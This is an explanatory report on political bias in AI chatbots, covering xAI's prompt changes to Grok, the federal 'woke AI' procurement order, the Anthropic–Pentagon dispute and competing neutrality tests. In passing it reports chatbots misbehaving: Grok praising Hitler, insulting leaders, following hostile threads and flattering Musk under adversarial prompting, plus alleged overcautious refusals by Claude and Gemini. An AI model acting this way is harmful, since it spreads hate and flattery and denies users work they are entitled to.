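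More than half of the answers moved to the right between the May version and the 11 July version, most strongly on government and the economy. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to choose one without neutral statistics, while the 6 July version answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two on 11 July, when it called the earlier idea "subjective fluff".

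Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describes its answers on social issues as having moved further left over the same months. The reporters also tested a business version that runs without xAI's political instructions, and its answers were much closer to the centre, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

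The comparison is good evidence that a few lines of text caused most of Grok's rightward shift. Brookings had guessed that fine-tuning explained the shift on one of its two quizzes, but the Times result suggests that xAI may not have needed it. Forty-one questions are a small sample, though, and a recreated chatbot answering a survey doesn't read hostile threads on X, so the test would have missed whatever went wrong on 8 July.

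Whether xAI's instructions slanted Grok also depends on what counts as neutral. The Decoder concludes that the slant in the public Grok was a deliberate editorial choice, because the version without instructions resembled mainstream chatbots. But Rozado's tests put most mainstream chatbots left of centre, so someone who trusts those tests could interpret the same results as xAI pulling a left-leaning model towards the middle.

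### Why a few words do so much, and so little

An instruction in a system prompt can affect responses on subjects its author didn't have in mind. In May, Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about television, whereas a person told to mention the country would probably have waited for the topic to come up.

Vague instructions can have even broader effects. xAI presumably wanted blunt answers on contested subjects when it asked for politically incorrect claims. But a language model learns what "politically incorrect" means from how people use it in text, and they use it for unfashionable views on tax, crude jokes and open racism. The instruction probably makes all of these more likely. xAI had asked for something closer to rudeness than to conservatism, and the July posts were rude in several languages and went beyond American politics. Grok insulted Poland's centrist prime minister,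 Donald Tusk, in obscene terms, and also attacked the leaders of the country's main conservative party. A Turkish court ordered a block on Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan.

On X, Grok also reads the posts around the question. An instruction to match a thread's tone is harmless when people are discussing football, but in a thread full of neo-Nazis, following it means writing something like another neo-Nazi post. Musk said afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, Roose quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who calls controlling a chatbot's subtler answers "a leading-edge technical problem" and says the outcome often depends on messy interactions between a few earlier decisions.

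The same prompts left Grok's answers on abortion largely unchanged. A system prompt affects which of its learned habits a model displays, but it doesn't erase any of them. If the model has learned one way of discussing abortion from a very large number of documents, a general instruction to distrust the media is unlikely to change it.

Musk attributes the models' leftward lean to their training text. In a July 2025 post that Maginative reproduces, he described a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense on the internet beside a much smaller right-wing one, and added, "The right doesn't write very much!" Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, gave The Daily Beast a less partisan explanation in 2023. He said training text favours the prevailing culture of the present over that of the past, because far fewer digital documents survive from the 1950s. This would fit the Times result fairly well, since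 attitudes to sex and race have changed a lot since the 1950s, while the argument over the size of government is much the same. Neither explanation is complete, because chatbots usually score further left than the base models that learned directly from the web.

Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI had also trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called *distillation*. This training may have given Grok some of the politics that xAI wanted to remove.

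Making Grok more conservative on every subject creates another problem, because some of the answers that conservatives dislike are correct. Roose's examples of Grok acting "like a liberal" include telling users that humans are changing the climate. A prompt that made the model more conservative on climate science would also make it less accurate. To correct only actual bias, xAI would have to decide subject by subject whether the answers conservatives dislike are biased.

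### Grokipedia

Musk is trying to change the source material with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers "woke". Grok writes some of the articles, and others are copied from Wikipedia, either with changes or almost word for word. Readers with an account can suggest corrections but can't edit articles themselves.

Grokipedia resembles a smaller version of Musk's June promise to rewrite human knowledge. If chatbots cite it or developers train on it, its version of events could influence answers without any instruction in a prompt. Its independence is doubtful, because its articles come either from Wikipedia or from a model trained on the same internet Musk complains about. A model that trains on its own articles may also reinforce its existing errors, and one company decides which corrections to accept.

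### Truth-seeking, or one man's views

xAI's defence of all this begins with the leftward slant that Rozado measured in most chatbots, early Grok included. If that slant is real, leaving it in place is also a political choice, and a developer that cares about truth should try to remove it. xAI says Grok is committed to "political neutrality". The company can also point out that Grok makes a poor mouthpiece. It has called Musk "the top misinformation spreader on X", and Platformer found that it often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues. When xAI learned that Grok 4 was consulting Musk's posts, it told the model that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from anything he or the company had said.

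Critics have focused on how xAI decides what to correct. An opinion piece in The Hill describes the Western civilisation episode, in which a user posted one of Grok's answers, Musk called it idiotic, and Grok's next answer matched one of Musk's long-standing obsessions. The piece concludes, "That is not neutrality." After Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech on 1 December 2026 about the politics of the people building AI, Molloy (2026) replied in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance seemed to make an exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it".

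The critics have the stronger argument about method. A company correcting a measured slant would start from the measurement and adjust the answers that scored badly. In both of the best-documented cases, xAI started from a post that annoyed its owner. The answer on political violence is especially awkward for the company because several studies supported Grok's original statement that right-wing violence was deadlier. The later answer said that the left was associated with more incidents, which is a different claim and doesn't show that the first was wrong.

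This does not refute xAI's broader point. The slant Musk complains of may be real even if his methods are arbitrary. xAI's rivals may not have a more principled way of deciding what counts as neutral, and the only difference may be that their owners complain about it less in public.

### What xAI changed, and what lasted

After the May incident, xAI announced three measures, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

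Within eight weeks, the checks and the monitoring performed badly in a serious incident. An update to the code around the prompt restored the old instructions, so a rule about who may edit the prompt might never have applied. The faulty code ran for 16 hours, during which Grok publicly praised Hitler. xAI said in its apology that it had deleted the code and rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse.

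xAI has kept publishing Grok's prompts for longer, though with gaps. In July 2025 Willison noticed that the prompts published up to then lacked some of the wording xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, about not being afraid to offend. He called the company's manual process for posting prompts inadequate and recommended an automatic one. The prompts were still public on xAI's GitHub page that October and, according to SourcePulse's third-party listing *grok-prompts*, in May 2026. Neither page shows whether the files match what Grok runs on. Even so, the published prompts let the Times rerun old versions of Grok, a test that would be harder with most other chatbots.

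Some corrections to Grok's behaviour did not last. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims after the Hitler posts and restored it a week later. That same month, xAI instructed Grok not to defer to Musk, but in November 2025 Grok began telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and as intelligent as Isaac Newton. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had tricked the model into flattery.

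The published prompts also reveal less as xAI changes other parts of the system. Grok 4.7 has a new base model and went through longer and harder training than its predecessor, as Deutscher reports. If xAI adjusts Grok's politics during training, the prompts on GitHub won't show it.

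## The US government's "woke AI" order and its break with Anthropic

Elon Musk could change Grok's politics because he controlled the company that made it. Conservatives who objected to the other leading models had no such control, but in 2025 they gained an ally in President Donald Trump, who could decide what the federal government bought. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to buy only truthful and politically neutral language models. In February 2026 he told them to stop using Anthropic's models altogether, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Trump used the word "woke" in both cases, although the second arose from a contract dispute rather than from the models' answers.

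### The Gemini pictures

In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew white historical figures as people of other races. According to Brookings, its inaccurate pictures included America's Founding Fathers, US senators from the 1800s and Nazis. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias during training. This mistake is easy to make because an image generator trained on ordinary web pictures may draw nearly every doctor as a white man, so its developer pushes it to vary the people it draws. Unless the developer makes an exception for history, the model may also vary the people it draws signing the Declaration of Independence.

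Conservatives took the pictures as proof of a "woke" agenda in Silicon Valley. Their case was stronger than usual because the pictures got the race of the Founding Fathers wrong, which is a plain factual error, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's quiz answers lean left.

Trump listed two more complaints in his 2025 order. One model had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. Another had told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, an answer that Becher (2025), in *Is Your Chatbot Really 'Woke'?*, also attributes to Gemini. Making models more accurate would correct the images of the Founding Fathers, and making them more consistent would lead them to treat all races the same way in such requests. Neither change would settle the apocalypse question, a moral puzzle much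 like the one about a racial slur that had bothered Musk.

### What the order requires

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order binds the heads of federal agencies, including the military departments and wholly government-owned corporations. It puts no duty on developers that don't sell to those agencies. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market, but that it shouldn't buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

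Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, *ideological neutrality*, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

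The neutrality principle also bars vendors from deliberately encoding partisan judgments, except those that users request or can readily see. This exception is wider than it looks, because Trump told his budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for example through its system prompt. A chatbot with an openly conservative prompt might therefore pass, as long as its factual answers were true. xAI already publishes Grok's prompts, so it seems well placed to comply.

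Trump's description of ideological bias is much more one-sided than the principles. He calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and an "existential threat to reliable AI", and he names no conservative ideology. His definition of DEI includes some clear misconduct, such as suppressing facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism". Social scientists study some of these subjects, and it isn't clear whether accurately summarising their research would count as incorporating the concepts.

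### What vendors have to disclose

Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and never mentions DEI elsewhere. A contract that follows Vought's wording would apply equally to a model with a hidden conservative slant and one with a hidden progressive slant.

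Agencies must ask language model vendors for a model card or similar document, user guides, and an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product. Vendors must also give users a way to complain about outputs that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it. Vought's optional list includes system prompts, the results of the vendor's own political bias tests, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Each agency decides whether to ask for bias results, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described the guidance as an instruction to vendors to measure and disclose political bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, because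 it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

The requirements applied to new contracts immediately. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and were supposed to amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. In a May 2026 acquisition letter, the Department of Energy (2026) describes the principles as mandatory in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

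Enforcement depends largely on complaints. Agencies must give their staff a way to report outputs that seem to break the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under Trump's order, the vendor must then pay for removing the model. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advises vendors to study the new clauses to reduce this risk.

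The guidance unexpectedly helps shared safety norms by giving companies that want federal customers a commercial reason to publish model cards, which used to be a voluntary practice. Gab and Trump Media, which don't appear to have published cards for their chatbots, would have to produce some documentation before selling the chatbots to an agency. But Vought also lists safety filters among the things an agency may want to examine for political bias. That makes some sense, because a filter can hide a slant, and it also means an official looking for "woke" AI may start with a developer's safety measures.

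### Is this neutrality?

Critics object that the order imposes a political view in the name of neutrality. Brookings warns against demands for conservative values "guised as neutrality" and argues that no language model can be truly neutral, since even a moderate position is a political one. Chirag Agrawal, a software engineer who specialises in model safety, told Becher that attempts to remove "wokeness" just replace one bias with another. Agrawal had also seen internal tests in which factual accuracy fell by more than 20 percent when models had to treat fringe claims as equal to established science. Those tests are unpublished, so the figure is hard to assess. Trump's order also does not require models to give fringe claims equal weight, and doing so would violate its truth-seeking principle.

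The government replies that it is only choosing what to buy, as any customer may, and that a city library does not censor the encyclopedias it decides not to buy. A developer can ignore the order and still sell to everyone else.

This reply is more convincing for a small customer than for the United States government. Developers would rather not maintain one model for officials and another for the public, so the government's contract terms could affect the models everybody uses. Becher notes that the government has spent more than $3 billion a year on AI research and development since 2022. That figure overstates the pressure on chatbot makers, since research grants aren't purchases of chatbots, but federal approval also helps companies attract other customers.

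So far there is little sign of such an effect. The Brookings test, which ran into the autumn of 2025, after Trump had signed the order, found no general move to the right among mainstream chatbots. But it was too early to measure the effect of contract terms that Vought had not yet written. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of their models' neutrality, but they could have done this to please customers as easily as to please Trump.

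The critics are right that in the order's preamble, Trump treats bias as something only the left does. Their case against the contract terms is weaker, because the terms are fairly mild and even-handed on paper. But much depends on which complaints officials pursue. An administration could apply Vought's neutral wording only to progressive answers, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

### Anthropic's two limits

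The government's harshest action against an AI company began as a disagreement between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The action was unrelated to the procedure in Vought's guidance.

The government and Anthropic had worked together well. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, says that American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the same month as the "woke AI" order, the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Government lawyers later pointed to an incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency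 had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Anthropic let military users do more with Claude than the public could, including analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. But the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI-controlled weapons kill without a person directing them. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon was doing with the model.

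In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in every AI contract, in a memo with a section on "responsible AI" headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits partly on technical grounds. He told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said AI had made possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a January email, he said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company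 wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

Anthropic objected on principle as well as on engineering grounds. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values. Making Claude more reliable might have resolved the objection to autonomous weapons, but it would have made mass surveillance easier.

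The Pentagon also had a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, elected officials, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters for how they fight a war. Someone could agree with this and still strongly oppose autonomous weapons.

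### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

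Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X. He accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and said no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

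Agencies that had no complaint about Claude dropped it within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency said they were ending all use, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that relied on Anthropic's models.

The negotiations continued. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of them, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo dated 2 March. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its formal designation the same day. By April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, to find and fix security weaknesses.

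### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. One, from 2010, covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert military systems. The other, a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, covers "any person" who may manipulate a product, and Congress assigned appeals under it to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same two limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling the company a threat, and no one in the record mentioned a supply chain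 risk until the dispute became public. Government lawyers had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining basis for calling the company a risk was "trust", as Lin put it, which officials had lost because Anthropic criticised them.

The judge's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic, as Amodei had offered to help it do. But the Pentagon can't use a government-wide ban to punish a critic as a warning to others.

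The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company could have "noble intentions" and still be a risk, because it might design a future Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

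Anthropic had argued that it has no "kill switch" and can't alter a model once the Pentagon has it. The majority answered that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic decides how to train them. The same is true of every AI developer, and all of them train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the government could label any of them a security risk after a disagreement about a refusal.

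Judge Karen Henderson raised much the same worry in her dissent. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The courts interpreted different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one, but their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. The majority was right that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was the trigger, clearly so because Hegseth had set a deadline. But that refusal doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army couldn't buy it. Lin's explanation fits those measures better.

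Lin's ruling prevents agencies from carrying out Trump's general ban, but the D.C. Circuit's allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force in the meantime.

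### The contract and the label

Trump's allies had called Anthropic "woke" well before the ultimatum. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused it of trying to "backdoor woke AI" and of promoting left-wing regulation. Becher reports that Amodei called this "inaccurate". So when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, the administration already had a political explanation for the refusal.

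The label doesn't fit the contract very well. In Lin's summary of the facts, no official complains that Claude gave left-wing answers. Michael's memo mentions "hidden biases", but as something a hostile company might conceal in a model, and it gives no example from Claude. Even if officials had found one, Trump's "woke AI" order would have been of little use, because Vought's guidance does not apply to national security systems, though he encourages agencies to follow it there.

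Support for the limits isn't confined to one party either. Many American conservatives and libertarians have long feared government surveillance, and doubts about whether a language model can be trusted with a weapon are unrelated to views on diversity. People who file legal briefs are not a representative sample of voters, but the briefs supporting Anthropic show that opposition to the designation clearly extended beyond the left. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists filings from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities, though their employers stood to gain from a rival's exclusion. AFPI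 says it filed the only outside brief on the government's side.

Amodei also came to see the dispute as political. In a memo to employees on 27 February, which The Information later published, he said the administration disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. Hegseth made his formal determination before the memo became public, so the memo can't have caused it. Amodei may have been right, but if employees believe that the company's limits brought on a partisan attack, defending those limits can start to feel like taking a side.

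There is some evidence that the punishment affected other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about its risks. They did not show, and neither did the associations, that any developer had dropped a safety limit as a result. But the warnings came early in the case, and a company that removes a safety limit from its next contract is unlikely to announce it.

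### How customers reacted

More than a hundred worried business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the government's actions meant for them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. Government lawyers replied that the company's valuation had risen. Lin answered that her injunction had held off the damage.

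OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". Unlike the government, some consumers moved toward Anthropic. A campaign urged people to leave ChatGPT, and Claude rose in the app rankings. The rise is weak evidence of a lasting change in the market, because rankings depend on recent downloads, which can come from people who try an app for a week and go back to their old one.

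The episode still runs against the idea that customers only reward a developer for refusing less. Anthropic had refused the US government, and much of the public attention this brought was favourable. It would be less encouraging if most of the new users were opponents of Trump. The limits would then have become a sign of political allegiance, and a developer that wanted conservative customers would have a reason to avoid similar ones. Download figures can't show whether this happened, because app stores don't record how their users vote.

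### Vance's speech

In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. He went further in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections. According to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he said that the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". Unless they were accountable to the American people, he said, "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat" and every answer.

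Vance may well be right about the personal opinions of many people in the industry, but that doesn't show that they deliberately put those opinions into their products. Rozado did not conclude that anyone intended the leftward lean he measured. The best-documented case of deliberate tuning is Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk, the one person Vance exempted.

Vance gave one example, saying that Claude "recently rewrote a homeowner's security system" so that it could no longer report an intruder's race or gender. If this happened as he described, the homeowner had good reason to be annoyed, because a description of a burglar is useful to the police. Claude might have done it because its training discourages sorting people by race, which is a sensible precaution against discrimination in many settings. Vance presented the change as progressive ideology, but it could equally be a clumsy safety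 measure, like the one that probably produced Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers.

He did not complain that models refuse to help with biological weapons or that developers test them before release, and none of the government's actions against "woke" AI has targeted those practices. The limits that officials have treated as partisan restrict what a particular user wants to do, whether that user is a homeowner or the Pentagon, and rest on the developer's own judgment about what is right or safe. Vance told his audience to ask of these machines, "who do they answer to?" Hegseth had asked much the same about Anthropic's contract.

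## Competing tests of political neutrality

Trump's order and Vance's complaint both assume that someone can tell whether a language model is politically neutral. Academics, journalists and developers have tried to measure this but have not agreed on a method. Most outside testers found that mainstream chatbots lean left by default, but they disagree about how far. Their results for Grok range from being the most left-slanted of the major models to consistently favoring Republican candidates.

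### The trouble with quizzes

The easiest method is to give a chatbot a political quiz written for people, as Brookings did with Arya, Truth Search and five mainstream products. Rozado has used such quizzes but warns that the centre of a quiz's scale may be in the wrong place. His other tests include checking whether a chatbot's wording is closer to that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress.

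The worry about where the Political Compass Test puts its centre has some basis. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) judged that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 of the test's 62 statements and left-wing on 20, so someone who tends to agree with any statement will score slightly to the right. The six models they tested still scored left of centre, so this flaw can't explain the models' lean and may hide some of it.

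*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on the same quiz in English, Spanish and French. The models' positions changed with the language, enough to affect comparisons between them.

### Asking American readers

In the Stanford study, political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let ordinary readers decide what counts as slanted. They asked 24 models questions on 30 political topics, then showed people pairs of answers without naming the models and asked which way each answer leaned. They collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

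On 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, according to Stanford's business school. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, because conservative suspicion can't explain them.

Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that when researchers asked models whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, readers rated the answer from Alibaba's Qwen as quite left-slanted, Gemini's as neutral and Amazon Nova's as fairly right-slanted.

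This method measures what matters for public trust, but an accurate answer can look slanted to a reader who has the facts wrong. The researchers reduced that risk by choosing questions that depend mostly on values. In May 2025 readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, but in a run later that summer they saw Grok as the most slanted. New models came out in between, so both rankings may have been right.

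### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests within five weeks of each other in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. For example, the neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the angry conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded".

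A version of GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

OpenAI's older models scored 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower. The models did well on calm questions and worse on angry ones, especially angry liberal ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so that figure doesn't show what share of the political answers were biased.

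Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests. One request might ask for an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other, made separately, for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether one response is better or the two are similarly helpful. The pair counts as even-handed if Claude gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half, according to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

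Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4.

OpenAI's test penalises a model for volunteering opinions, whereas Anthropic's mainly checks whether the model helps both sides equally well. A model could satisfy Anthropic's test by writing excellent essays for and against a wealth tax, and still tell anyone who asks that the rich should pay more tax.

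Hall's main objection is that both companies use their own models as judges. A model with a political slant may fail to detect the same slant in an answer, and he found that AI graders often disagree with the American public about which answers are slanted. Claude rated two competitors slightly above itself, so Anthropic's results show no sign of crude favouritism, but Claude may still favour models that share its standards for a good answer. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample instead, Llama's score changed the most. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one only said that the issue was complex.

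Anthropic reports that the two graders agreed on 92 percent of pairs, but most pairs were even-handed, so the graders would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only a moderate 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The test conditions also differed, since Claude had its usual system prompt, with instructions to be balanced on politics, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Gemini still scored highest, but GPT-5 might have done better with a similar prompt.

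Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the companies' tests proprietary and opaque in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. That description fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions, while Anthropic released its full set of questions and grading prompts for anyone to use.

### Thirty-word answers

The Washington Post borrowed the political scientists' questions for its own test in June 2026. The newspaper asked six models to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

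OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The left-only share was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 percent for Arya, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

OpenAI and Google told the Post they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers it got. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context when it discusses politics. The objection is reasonable, because a model limited to 30 words may drop the opposing view to save space. But Gemini nearly always included both sides within the same limit, so the limit doesn't explain the differences between models.

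The winner did not necessarily behave best. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model that gave both sides would have to weaken its commitment to one of these. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about".

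### Forcing a choice of candidate

Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. Both models could search the web. Convovo told them to give one name and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Grok named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than a tenth of the races.

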